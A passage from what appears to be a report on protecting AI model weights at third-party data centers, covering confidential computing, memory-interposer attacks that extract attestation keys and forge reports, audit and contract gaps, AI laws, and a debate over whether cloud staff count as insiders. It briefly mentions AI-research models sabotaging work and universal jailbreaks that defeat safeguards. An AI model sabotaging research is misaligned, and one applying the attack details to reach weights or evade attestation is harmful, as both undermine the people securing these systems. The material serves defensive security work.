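Both companies also need to know that the finished program matches the source code they inspected. If the build process gives identical output every time, they can each build the program from that source and compare the results. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on private AI services, criticizes Google's Private AI Compute because Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program, which makes the service's promises hard for outsiders to check.

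An assessor can test the key service by asking the lab to start three versions of the loading program on a spare server: a copy with one small change, a retired version, and the current version in debug mode, which lets an administrator watch what the program does. The key service should not release keys to any of them.

### What Anthropic's paper requires

The paper starts from three parties who do not trust each other: the model's owner, the user who sends it data, and the company that provides the computers. Each should be able to take part without giving the others its secrets. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic take three requirements from RAND:

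- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created and stored inside the TEE.
- The code in the TEE is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and uses the weights only as the AI workload requires.

The paper also suggests that a lab may want to keep such weights inside TEEs from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly. But it covers only running finished models, not training, backups or the links between AI chips. *OpenPcc* notes that the paper is a high-level overview without deployable software. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic thought a secure design needed in 2025, but not evidence that any Anthropic site has one.

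### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon has instead tried to remove its own employees' access to customer data on its ordinary cloud servers. Its Nitro System consists of the management cards in each server, a security chip that guards the firmware, and a small hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers. AWS says there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to these servers. Administrators maintain them through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data.

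In 2022 Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review these claims. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, examine seven:

- Employees can't log in to the underlying server.
- Administrative commands can't reach customer content.
- Employees can't read customer content on a server's own storage or on encrypted network drives.
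- Employees can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization.
- The system logs every use of these commands.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, and no employee can install code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan found that the design fully supports all seven claims. The storage claim has an exception, since customers can still choose unencrypted network drives. Administrators get short-lived permissions for particular machines, and quotas limit how many machines one person could affect.

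The review consisted mostly of interviewing Nitro's engineers and reading Amazon's internal documents. Redford and Kuan did no hands-on testing and did not check whether the finished system matches the design. They excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the cards' firmware and software, and physical security. An assessor can cite the report as evidence that Amazon designed Nitro without a login for its administrators, but not as evidence of what a technician could do by opening a server. The report is also more than three years old.

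Nitro also leaves the customer dependent on Amazon as a company. Amazon designs the cards, signs the software and decides on updates. If it signed a version that gave someone access, for example because of a government order, the controls on individual employees would not prevent this. Nitro therefore protects a lab considerably better against one bribed administrator than against Amazon itself.

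Since the review, Amazon has added mathematical proofs for part of the system. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a new component that controls all access to customers' memory. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and show that nobody unauthorized can read or change its private data. They depend on the hardware and the compiler working correctly. The component runs only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, so an assessor should check whether the lab's AI servers run it. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would answer some of the questions Redford and Kuan left open.

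### Attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) that use cheap hardware. In each, the attacker plugs a small device called an interposer, which can observe or redirect the encrypted data, between a memory module and its motherboard slot.

The attacks work because a processor that writes the same data to the same memory address twice produces the same encrypted result both times. An attacker who watches for long enough can recognize repeated values and work out secret keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that an earlier Intel design for consumer processors resisted these attacks by changing the encryption with every write. Server processors have far more memory, and keeping track of every write to it reduces speed and takes up space.

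| Attack | Memory type | Reported cost | Affected products |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel's SGX; AMD's SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX and TDX; AMD's SEV-SNP; indirectly, Nvidia's confidential computing |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the makers' names for their TEE technologies. The cost figures for the first two attacks come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and the figure for TEE.fail comes from The Hacker News (2025).

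TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI data centers because it works on current servers. It also requires control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, puts it at about 15. A burglar would find it hard to get both physical and kernel access, but many cluster operators have both because they employ the technicians who open the servers and the administrators who run them.

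The researchers extracted attestation keys, including some from fully updated machines. They used one to forge a report with nonsensical measurements, which still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level. They also used the stolen keys to run unprotected AI workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation, though they did not break the encryption inside Nvidia's chips.

Forged reports are dangerous because an attacker can produce them without opening the lab's own server. If a key service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, someone could buy one server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the weights. The lab should record the identity of each processor when it enters the cluster, and release decryption keys only to those processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes something similar, in which the organization that hosts a machine also vouches for it. That would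 stop a stranger with a server at home, but a dishonest host could still vouch for a machine it had tampered with.

Some attacks succeed without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind attestation reports from AMD's older Milan processors. A lab can protect itself by having its key service reject Milan processors, but then it can't use them for model weights.

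### Why makers exclude physical attacks

AMD replied to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because its design never covered physical attacks. Intel gives the same reason in *TEE.fail* (2025). The encryption is built into the processor, so fixing it would require new hardware rather than a software update.

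These products exclude physical attacks because of the customers they were made for. Most cloud customers worry about hackers, other tenants and remote administrators. Protecting a chip from someone who has it on a workbench is a different and much more expensive problem, which makers leave to whoever guards the building. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's design assumes that the company running the hypervisor is hostile, but that the company hosting the hardware will not attack it physically. In the cloud these are typically the same company.

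The distinction matters to a lab that worries about its operator because the operator may run the guards, cages and escorts that would keep an attacker away from the memory slots. The table shows who at the operator could still do what, assuming the lab holds the keys.

| Who | What they could do to a server that uses a TEE |
|---|---|
| Network administrator | Cut the connection, but not read encrypted traffic |
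| Administrator with root or BMC access | Stop the machine, but not read the TEE's memory |
| Technician who takes a drive | Get encrypted weights, which are useless without the key |
| Technician and administrator together | Attack the memory of an affected processor, and possibly get the weights |

The first two rows also show that a TEE gives no protection against outages, which AMD's design is not meant to prevent. The control table also has to include the chip maker, because a flaw in its firmware or the theft of its signing keys could undo the protection.

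After an earlier physical attack called BadRAM, AMD added a memory check at server startup, and attestation reports now show whether the check was completed. The interposer in Battering RAM evades this check by behaving normally during startup and becoming malicious only afterwards. So no current Intel or AMD product clearly meets the first of the three requirements in Anthropic's paper, protection against physical attacks.

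### How far it works in a training cluster

Confidential computing is already practical for running many trained models. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran models on the same server of eight Nvidia B200 chips with and without it. Confidential computing reduced speed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Their company has an interest in low figures, but they say that Nvidia independently reports similar results.

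Training had a higher overhead, about 10–13%, because the chips exchange far more data and have to encrypt all of it. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be like losing roughly 10,000 of them. The measurement covers only one server, though, and a cluster of that size would need 12,500 such servers.

Connecting servers is harder because, when confidential computing is on, Nvidia's chips block GPUDirect RDMA, the technique that normally lets a network card read data directly from an AI chip's memory. The data must instead pass through the main processors at both ends. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path to each chip carried about 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) a second. The back-end network ports in such servers commonly run at 400 gigabits a second, so the chips could use at most a fifth of that speed. They did not measure training across servers, but a large run would probably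 slow down much more than 13%. An emerging standard called TDISP would let the network card and the AI chip exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers used in the tests did not yet support it in June 2026.

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected boundary from the server to the rack. Announced in January 2026, it encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Partners were expected to offer it from the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, and Nvidia now says it is in full production.

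Even so, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks, joined by InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA says its protection covers "the full rack-scale platform", which may not include traffic between racks. The lab would have to encrypt that traffic separately. If the network cards do the encrypting and the operator administers the cards, the operator may also control the keys, so the assessor would still have to find out who holds them.

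These results also don't carry over to other chips, such as the Google TPUs that Anthropic uses, so a lab that trains on several kinds of chip has to show what each one protects. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that they think both still need work.

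For now, a lab may run its finished model inside TEEs but train it on servers where the operator can read the weights. The control table should therefore have separate rows for training the model and running it. If the lab trained the model outside a TEE, the assessor should also ask who destroyed the unencrypted copies and what record exists of the destruction.

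## What audits, contracts and government rules cover

Few assessors get to test every door, key service and baseboard management controller (BMC) at a site, so most depend on audit reports, certificates and contracts for most controls. A company that commissions an audit normally limits its scope to its own business, so when five companies share a site, some doors and devices can fall outside the scope of every audit.

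### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud providers publish tables showing how they divide security duties with customers. Typically the provider secures the building, hardware and network, and the customer secures its accounts, data and programs.

Such a table is a good first draft of the "contractual right" column, but it has only two parties. It groups a landlord, a guard company and a chip maker's engineers with the provider, although the provider may have no authority over some of them. The table also lists duties but not technical abilities. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design when a provider's employees can open a customer's logs and dashboards without permission, and few shared-responsibility tables have a row for such access.

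### SOC 2 reports and the subcontractors they leave out

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. In 2025 Patel and colleagues still found many smaller neoclouds with neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001, including some on a list of AMD's cloud partners.

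The audited company writes a description of its system, and the auditor tests the controls in that description. If the company depends on a subcontractor, such as its data center landlord, it can treat the subcontractor in two ways.

| | Carve-out | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor tests | The company's own controls, including how it supervises the subcontractor | Both companies' controls |
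| What the subcontractor does | Nothing; the company lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor runs | Opens its records to the auditor and signs its own statement |
| How common | The usual choice | Rare, because the subcontractor has to cooperate |
| What an assessor should request | The subcontractor's own report, for the same building and dates | The list of buildings where the auditor ran tests |

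Accountants call the assumed controls in a carve-out "complementary subservice organization controls". They call the controls that the company expects its customers to carry out "complementary user entity controls". The auditor's opinion holds only if the subcontractor and the customers carry out these controls, and the auditor doesn't check that they do.

A neocloud's audit report might cover a period ending in September, and its landlord's a period ending in June. Companies often cover the months in between with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor has tested that statement. A new campus may also be missing from the list of locations, or have only a Type 1 report because it hasn't operated long enough for a Type 2. A report with a clean opinion can still include failed tests, which the auditor lists near the end.

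### ISO 27001 certificates

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited firm certifies a company for three years and checks on it at least once a year. The company chooses which of its activities and sites to include, and the certificate describes this scope in a sentence or two. For example, a lab can be certified for "development of AI models at the San Francisco office" even if its model weights are stored in Texas, outside the certificate's scope.

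The Statement of Applicability is the more useful document. The 2022 edition of the standard has an annex of 93 controls, and the statement records which ones the company applies and why it leaves out the rest. Fourteen of the controls are physical, and a lab with no data center of its own may legitimately replace most of these with supervision of its suppliers. Companies often keep the statement confidential, so the assessor may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see it.

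### Inherited controls in FedRAMP

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies. A service built on an approved service can inherit some of that service's controls. For example, a lab that sells agencies a chatbot hosted in Amazon's government region can list the doors, cameras and fire protection in its security plan as inherited from Amazon. The lab's assessor then relies on Amazon's approval instead of visiting the building.

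Inheritance avoids much duplicate work, and it is stricter than a SOC 2 carve-out because the underlying service needs its own approval. But the customer has to take much of the provider's security on trust. According to an older Department of Defense guide, an organization that uses outside IT services has "no direct control" over how the provider applies or assesses the required controls.

A FedRAMP approval also covers only the service inside its boundary. The lab may have trained the model at a neocloud's site that no federal assessor has examined, and copies of the weights may still be there. The approval is therefore good evidence about the security of the servers that answer agencies' questions, but weak evidence about the security of the training cluster.

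### Three clean reports and an unwatched door

Suppose a property company runs a building, a neocloud rents one hall in it, and a lab rents all the servers in that hall as bare metal.

- **The landlord** has a Type 2 report with no failed tests. It covers the gate, the lobby, the badge system and the main entrance to each hall. The landlord expects its tenants to manage access inside their own halls.
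- **The neocloud** also has a clean Type 2 report, which carves out the landlord. The neocloud assumes that the landlord controls all physical access to the servers.
- **The lab** has an ISO 27001 certificate for its head office. It treats the neocloud as a supplier and reads the neocloud's report once a year.

A door at the back of the hall leads to a corridor with cooling pumps. The landlord's cooling contractor opens it twice a week with an ordinary key, which leaves no record. The landlord's auditor skipped the door because it is part of the tenant's hall, and the neocloud's auditor skipped it because physical access is the landlord's job. The lab's auditor confirmed that somebody at the lab had read the neocloud's report. All three audit reports are accurate, but nobody has a list of who holds the key.

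A firmware update and a log could go astray at the same site:

| | Landlord's report | Neocloud's report | Lab's certificate | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on a replacement network card | Not the landlord's equipment | Covers updates by the neocloud's staff, but the server maker's engineer installed this one | Covers the operating system, which runs on the server and not on the card | Altered firmware stays on the card when the lab reinstalls the server |
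| Login records from the BMCs | Not the landlord's equipment | Covers logins to the cloud platform; bare-metal BMCs use a separate system | Covers logs from the lab's own software | Someone restarts a server at night and nobody reviews the record |

An assessor could find the door without a site visit, in about an hour, by comparing the landlord's and the neocloud's lists of the controls they assume others provide. The landlord expects tenants to control access inside the hall, while the neocloud expects the landlord to do it.

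The firmware and the log are harder to find this way because neither company lists an assumption about them. The assessor can instead pick one server, trace everything that happened to it in the past month, including repairs, firmware changes, BMC logins and visits to its row, and check which report covers each event. One server isn't enough at a provider with several kinds of service. Nanos and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure met the minimum versions for two components in one environment but ran an outdated Nvidia driver in another.

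The door can be fixed inexpensively with a badge reader that sends its records to the neocloud and the lab, and a mention in next year's system description. The BMC logs and the firmware probably require a contract change.

### Contract clauses that give a tenant real control

Contracts often contain a clause on each of the subjects below. The wording determines whether the tenant can prevent something, or only complain afterwards.

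| Subject | Wording that gives control | Wording that gives little |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and logs | Tenant hires the guards for its halls and receives door records live | Landlord provides "appropriate" security and shares records on request |
| Staff | Tenant sees names in advance and can have anyone removed the same day | Provider screens its own staff |
| Entry | Only with an escort whom the tenant picks; provider reports emergency entries within an hour | Entry after "reasonable notice" |
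| Audit | Tenant and its auditors can visit unannounced and copy logs, including at subcontractors | Provider sends its SOC 2 report once a year |
| Breach notice | Within 24 hours of a suspicion, including suspicions about the provider's own staff | "Without undue delay" after the provider confirms a loss of customer data |
| Firmware | Tenant approves each version and can check samples | Provider keeps firmware "up to date" |
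| Subcontractors | A list of names, the same duties for each, and a right to refuse newcomers | Provider "remains responsible" for subcontractors |
| Sale and lenders | Tenant's consent, and time to remove weights first | Notice after the event |

These clauses don't bind a landlord whose only contract is with the neocloud. The lab can ask such a landlord for a direct agreement.

Compensation can't recover stolen weights, and cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. Rights that let the customer act are more useful, such as the right to cut off the provider's BMC access immediately, remove the drives, or end the contract without a penalty.

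The event that triggers a breach notice matters as much as the deadline. A clause that requires notice only after the operator "confirms" a loss would have allowed much of the 16-month delay at the Chinese operator where hackers stole customers' logins.

Requiring the lab to approve firmware can delay security fixes and leave its servers vulnerable in the meantime. A sensible clause gives the lab perhaps 48 hours to object to an urgent fix, after which the provider may install it. The clause should also set a deadline for the provider, because one provider in the SemiAnalysis tests fixed a serious exposure within a week, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months. Nanos and colleagues also recommend that neoclouds join an Nvidia program that warns members of flaws before publication, and a lab could make membership a condition of the contract.

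Few customers can get all of this. A lab that fills a whole campus has a lot of bargaining power, because the project's loans may depend on the rent it pays. A startup with 64 chips on a shared network will have to accept the standard contract. Patel and colleagues report that many companies don't have a security checklist for choosing a provider.

A lab should test the security clauses in its contract with a data center provider before it moves model weights there. For example, it can ask for the current list of badge holders on a Saturday and time the response. If the provider takes two weeks to produce the list, it probably isn't using it to control access.

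### How the Pentagon defines "on-premises"

The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), published by DISA, the agency that runs the US Defense Department's networks, defines "on-premises" by control. The term covers property that the department owns or controls, inside a protected perimeter and under the direct control of its personnel and security policies. Leased commercial space qualifies if it meets those conditions. A shipping container of a cloud company's servers, parked beside a military data center and connected to its network, can also qualify. Servers that the department owns, in a building that others control, are normally off-premises.

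Some space in a commercial data center can still count as "virtually on-premises". The main conditions are:

- The equipment and its management systems serve only the department, or a community of its users.
- Administrators manage the equipment from a separate network zone, using dedicated workstations or dedicated virtual desktops.
- The equipment stands in its own cage or room, or at least in locked cabinets whose sides nobody can remove.
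- An automated system controls entry by card or biometrics and logs who comes and goes.
- Escorts accompany visitors as needed, and the facility owner watches the outside of the space with cameras and intrusion alarms.

These conditions would make a good starting point for a lab, but a lab that worries about its landlord should also require its own cameras inside the space and keep its own copy of the entry log. DISA "highly" recommends but does not require that the department run its own cameras and motion sensors inside, and the entry system may belong to the facility owner. A space could therefore qualify even if the landlord held the only record of who went in.

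The duties also apply to subcontractors, including maintenance companies that could affect the security of the service. Before approving a service for sensitive unclassified data, the department looks at who administers the equipment and how its management network connects to the provider's corporate network. DISA sets no specific requirement for that connection, although a hacker in a provider's office systems might use it to reach the BMCs.

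These rules require the data to stay under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States. Officials must check the provider's terms to make sure another country's law doesn't apply to data stored in American buildings. A lab that rents from a foreign neocloud, such as Nscale, could make the same check.

### Why some aircraft leases must name the operator

Aircraft leasing has a similar split between owners and operators. US aviation rules define operational control as authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. The business aviation association NBAA (2020) explains that in a "dry lease", the owner supplies only the aircraft, while the customer provides the crew and has operational control. In a "wet lease", the owner also supplies a crew.

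The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 91-37B* reports that some customers did not realize they were legally responsible for operational control. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.23, is meant to prevent this (eCFR, *Truth-in-leasing clause requirement in leases and conditional sales contracts*). It requires the lease of a US-registered civil aircraft heavier than 12,500 pounds to end with a paragraph in large print, just above the signatures. The paragraph gives the name, address and signature of the person responsible for operational control, who certifies that they understand their duties. Many leases that involve airlines and other certified operators are exempt.

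The customer has to mail a copy to the FAA within 24 hours, carry another on the aircraft, and notify the local FAA office at least 48 hours before the first flight. The FAA's copy is normally confidential.

According to FAA inspector guidance (2020), the agency reaches its own conclusion about who has operational control of an aircraft, even if the lease explicitly gives it to one party.

The FAA requires leases of large aircraft to name who has operational control. Data center leases have no equivalent rule, but a lab could write one into its contracts. A single name wouldn't be enough, since one company may control the doors and another the servers' baseboard management controllers. The contract's last page could list each layer of the site with the company that operates it, and a manager from each company would sign for its rows. The assessor should then check the page against how the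 site is actually run, as an FAA inspector would for an aircraft lease.

### What the AI laws and the White House accord ask

The new laws on frontier AI place security duties on the company that develops the model. A landlord or neocloud that doesn't train such a model has no duties under these laws, so a lab has to pass its obligations on to these companies by contract.

| Rule | Status | What it asks about protecting weights | Must the lab report a theft that injures nobody? |
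|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish security practices for unreleased weights | Not as a theft |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to comply with the binding AI Act | Specific measures, including physical ones | Yes, if the breach is serious |
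| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific | No |

#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists. One is how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That wording covers a neocloud's technicians whether or not they count as insiders. But the law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't require developers to name their sites. Developers can also redact details from the published version to protect their security.

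Under the reporting rule, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). If a technician at a rented site copied a model and sold it, the lab would not have to report the theft on that ground unless the theft led to death or injury.

New York and Illinois probably have the same gap, since MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither deadline helps much if the neocloud waits a month to tell the lab about the incident.

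#### Illinois

Illinois also requires the framework to cover the security of unreleased weights (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent firm, required from January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the result (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

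According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. That could let the auditor see which sites hold the model weights. But the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so if that framework doesn't mention landlords, the developer could pass without anyone visiting a building.

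An auditor who wants to visit needs permission from the neocloud and perhaps the landlord, and the law doesn't require either to give it. Data center contracts often last ten years or more, so a lab that signs one in 2026 should extend its audit rights to outside auditors in that contract. Adding this provision in 2028 would probably cost more.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific about physical security than the American laws. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. For unreleased weights, the code calls for:

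- a register of every device and location that stores them;
- encryption during storage and transfer, and confidential computing where appropriate;
- access to data centers only for people who need it;
- regular inspections for unauthorized people and devices.

None of these measures depends on who owns the building. The register is especially useful to an assessor because a complete one would include the neocloud's storage and any copies left at an old training site. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals, so an assessor can't assume that a signatory inspects its rented halls. The code also treats the theft of weights by itself as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days.

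#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

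The accord's controls deal mainly with what a model might do. They cover risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). None of the four layers mentions stolen weights, data center buildings or the companies that run them. An external auditor could therefore do all the work set out in the accord without looking at a rented site. Amazon and Microsoft, which host models for other developers, didn't sign it, and neither did any company that mainly rents out AI chips.

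The companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and could use those meetings to add standards for securing model weights at rented sites.

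## Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

Labs largely decide for themselves which thieves they will defend against, and some publish their decisions. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the cloud companies hosting Anthropic's models could steal the weights, and that Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to be protected against this. Anthropic employees disagreed. Much of the argument was about whether people who work for Amazon, Google or Microsoft can be "insiders", a group that the policy partly excluded from the thieves Anthropic promised to defend against.

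### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force at the time, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

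Anthropic reprinted the full security standard that month. It sorts attackers into those it covers and those it leaves out:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from undiscovered flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
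| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state |

A footnote to the words "internal employees" defines the two kinds of insider. A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. The footnote does not specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic.

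Anthropic had widened this exclusion only on May 14, 2025. It says the policy previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for the change. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would probably involve many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model therefore did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

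### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case has five steps:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Weights that need ASL-3 protection are on machines in many of these companies' ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of the companies could order an espionage team to take the weights. The team could alter the door records, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of the model starts on a different machine.
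4. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a running server could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore vulnerable to a kind of attacker it promised to resist, and is probably violating its policy.

He inferred the weights' locations from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, supports his inference by listing Claude Opus 4.6 as a model that requires ASL-3 protections and is available through all three companies' clouds.

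Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings or tamper-proof records of who had entered. Even with cameras, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that its servers were where the provider said. He based the claim about extraction partly on a paper on confidential computing by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. He took the paper's recommendations as a sign that the data centers Anthropic used did not yet follow them.

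He also thought the exemption for about ten very capable non-state groups did not apply, because people with access to the building would not need new attack chains or undiscovered flaws. He added that if companies like Amazon and Google counted as such groups, it would be hard to keep the list to about ten.

Habryka wanted to know whether the policy meant anything. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and said he did not know whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. In a postscript he suggested that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than the other two companies' and might be open to a wider range of attackers, but he offered only their reputation as evidence and stressed his uncertainty.

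### What Anthropic's people replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that doing so would have been a violation. He also said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

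Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. If so, he said, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update addressed the concern, and added comments off the record.

Clinton's public answer doesn't settle the question, because a lab can apply the same protections in every cloud and still be vulnerable to a cloud executive if it never designed them to stop one.

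Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, gave a more direct answer, which he described as separate from Clinton's. He said the May update put the threat Habryka described out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had executive-approved teams dedicated to stealing from partners. He thought executives were unlikely to approve such theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

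Karnofsky's main concern about models at this level was individual terrorists or small terrorist groups. He thought that security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough to address this concern, and that theft by a cloud company would not add much risk.

### Three meanings of "insider"

Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support his broader reading of the term. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorized access, because such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

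Habryka replied that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He had also asked language models, and their answers supported his view. This is weak evidence, since he chose the people and the questions. His better argument was that the broad reading leads to a strange result, in which Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them, and a theft by that executive would not break the policy.

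Another commenter searched RAND's report on securing model weights for the word "insider". One passage gives "company employees" as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are other kinds. Nearly everywhere else, the report mentions only employees.

The text of Anthropic's policy supports Habryka's position. The definition depends on the phrase "internal employees", and the reasons given for the May change mention only employees. An older part of the policy puts the insider risk program under "Workforce" and the security of vendors under "Supply chain". Anthropic's report on ASL-3 also lists cloud providers among the possible targets of outsiders, not among the attackers. Anthropic does require its partners to have their own protections against insider threats, which is some evidence for the other side, but a person can be an insider at Amazon without being one at Anthropic.

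Later in the exchange, Karnofsky explained that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights, but the footnote refers to access to the *systems* that process them. He wrote that he had asked around and was still not sure why it was worded that way. The table shows whom Anthropic's promise would cover under each reading.

| Possible thief | Insiders are Anthropic's own people | Insiders are all who can access the machines | Insiders are all with authorized access to the weights |
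|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Cloud employee authorized to handle the weights | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| Cloud technician who can open the server but has no authorization | Covered | Left out | Covered |
| Cloud executive who can send that technician | Covered | Probably left out | Covered, unless also authorized |

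Karnofsky's clarification brought him and Habryka closer on wording, but they disagreed about how secure Anthropic was. Karnofsky counted partner employees who can physically reach the machines, but have no authorized access to the weights, among the attackers Anthropic must resist. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, although he said that he did not know all the details and that the judgment was not his to make. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected.

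### How many people are involved

Habryka estimated that about 2,000 to 3,000 people counted as sophisticated insiders under the broad definition. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at partner companies, and that he did not think thousands of people at partners had authorized access to model weights.

The two sides were counting different people. Hardly anyone at a cloud company needs permission to read Anthropic's weights, but many employees repair or administer servers, or manage those who do. Habryka objected that authorization is irrelevant to a list of potential thieves, because a thief is by definition willing to do something unauthorized.

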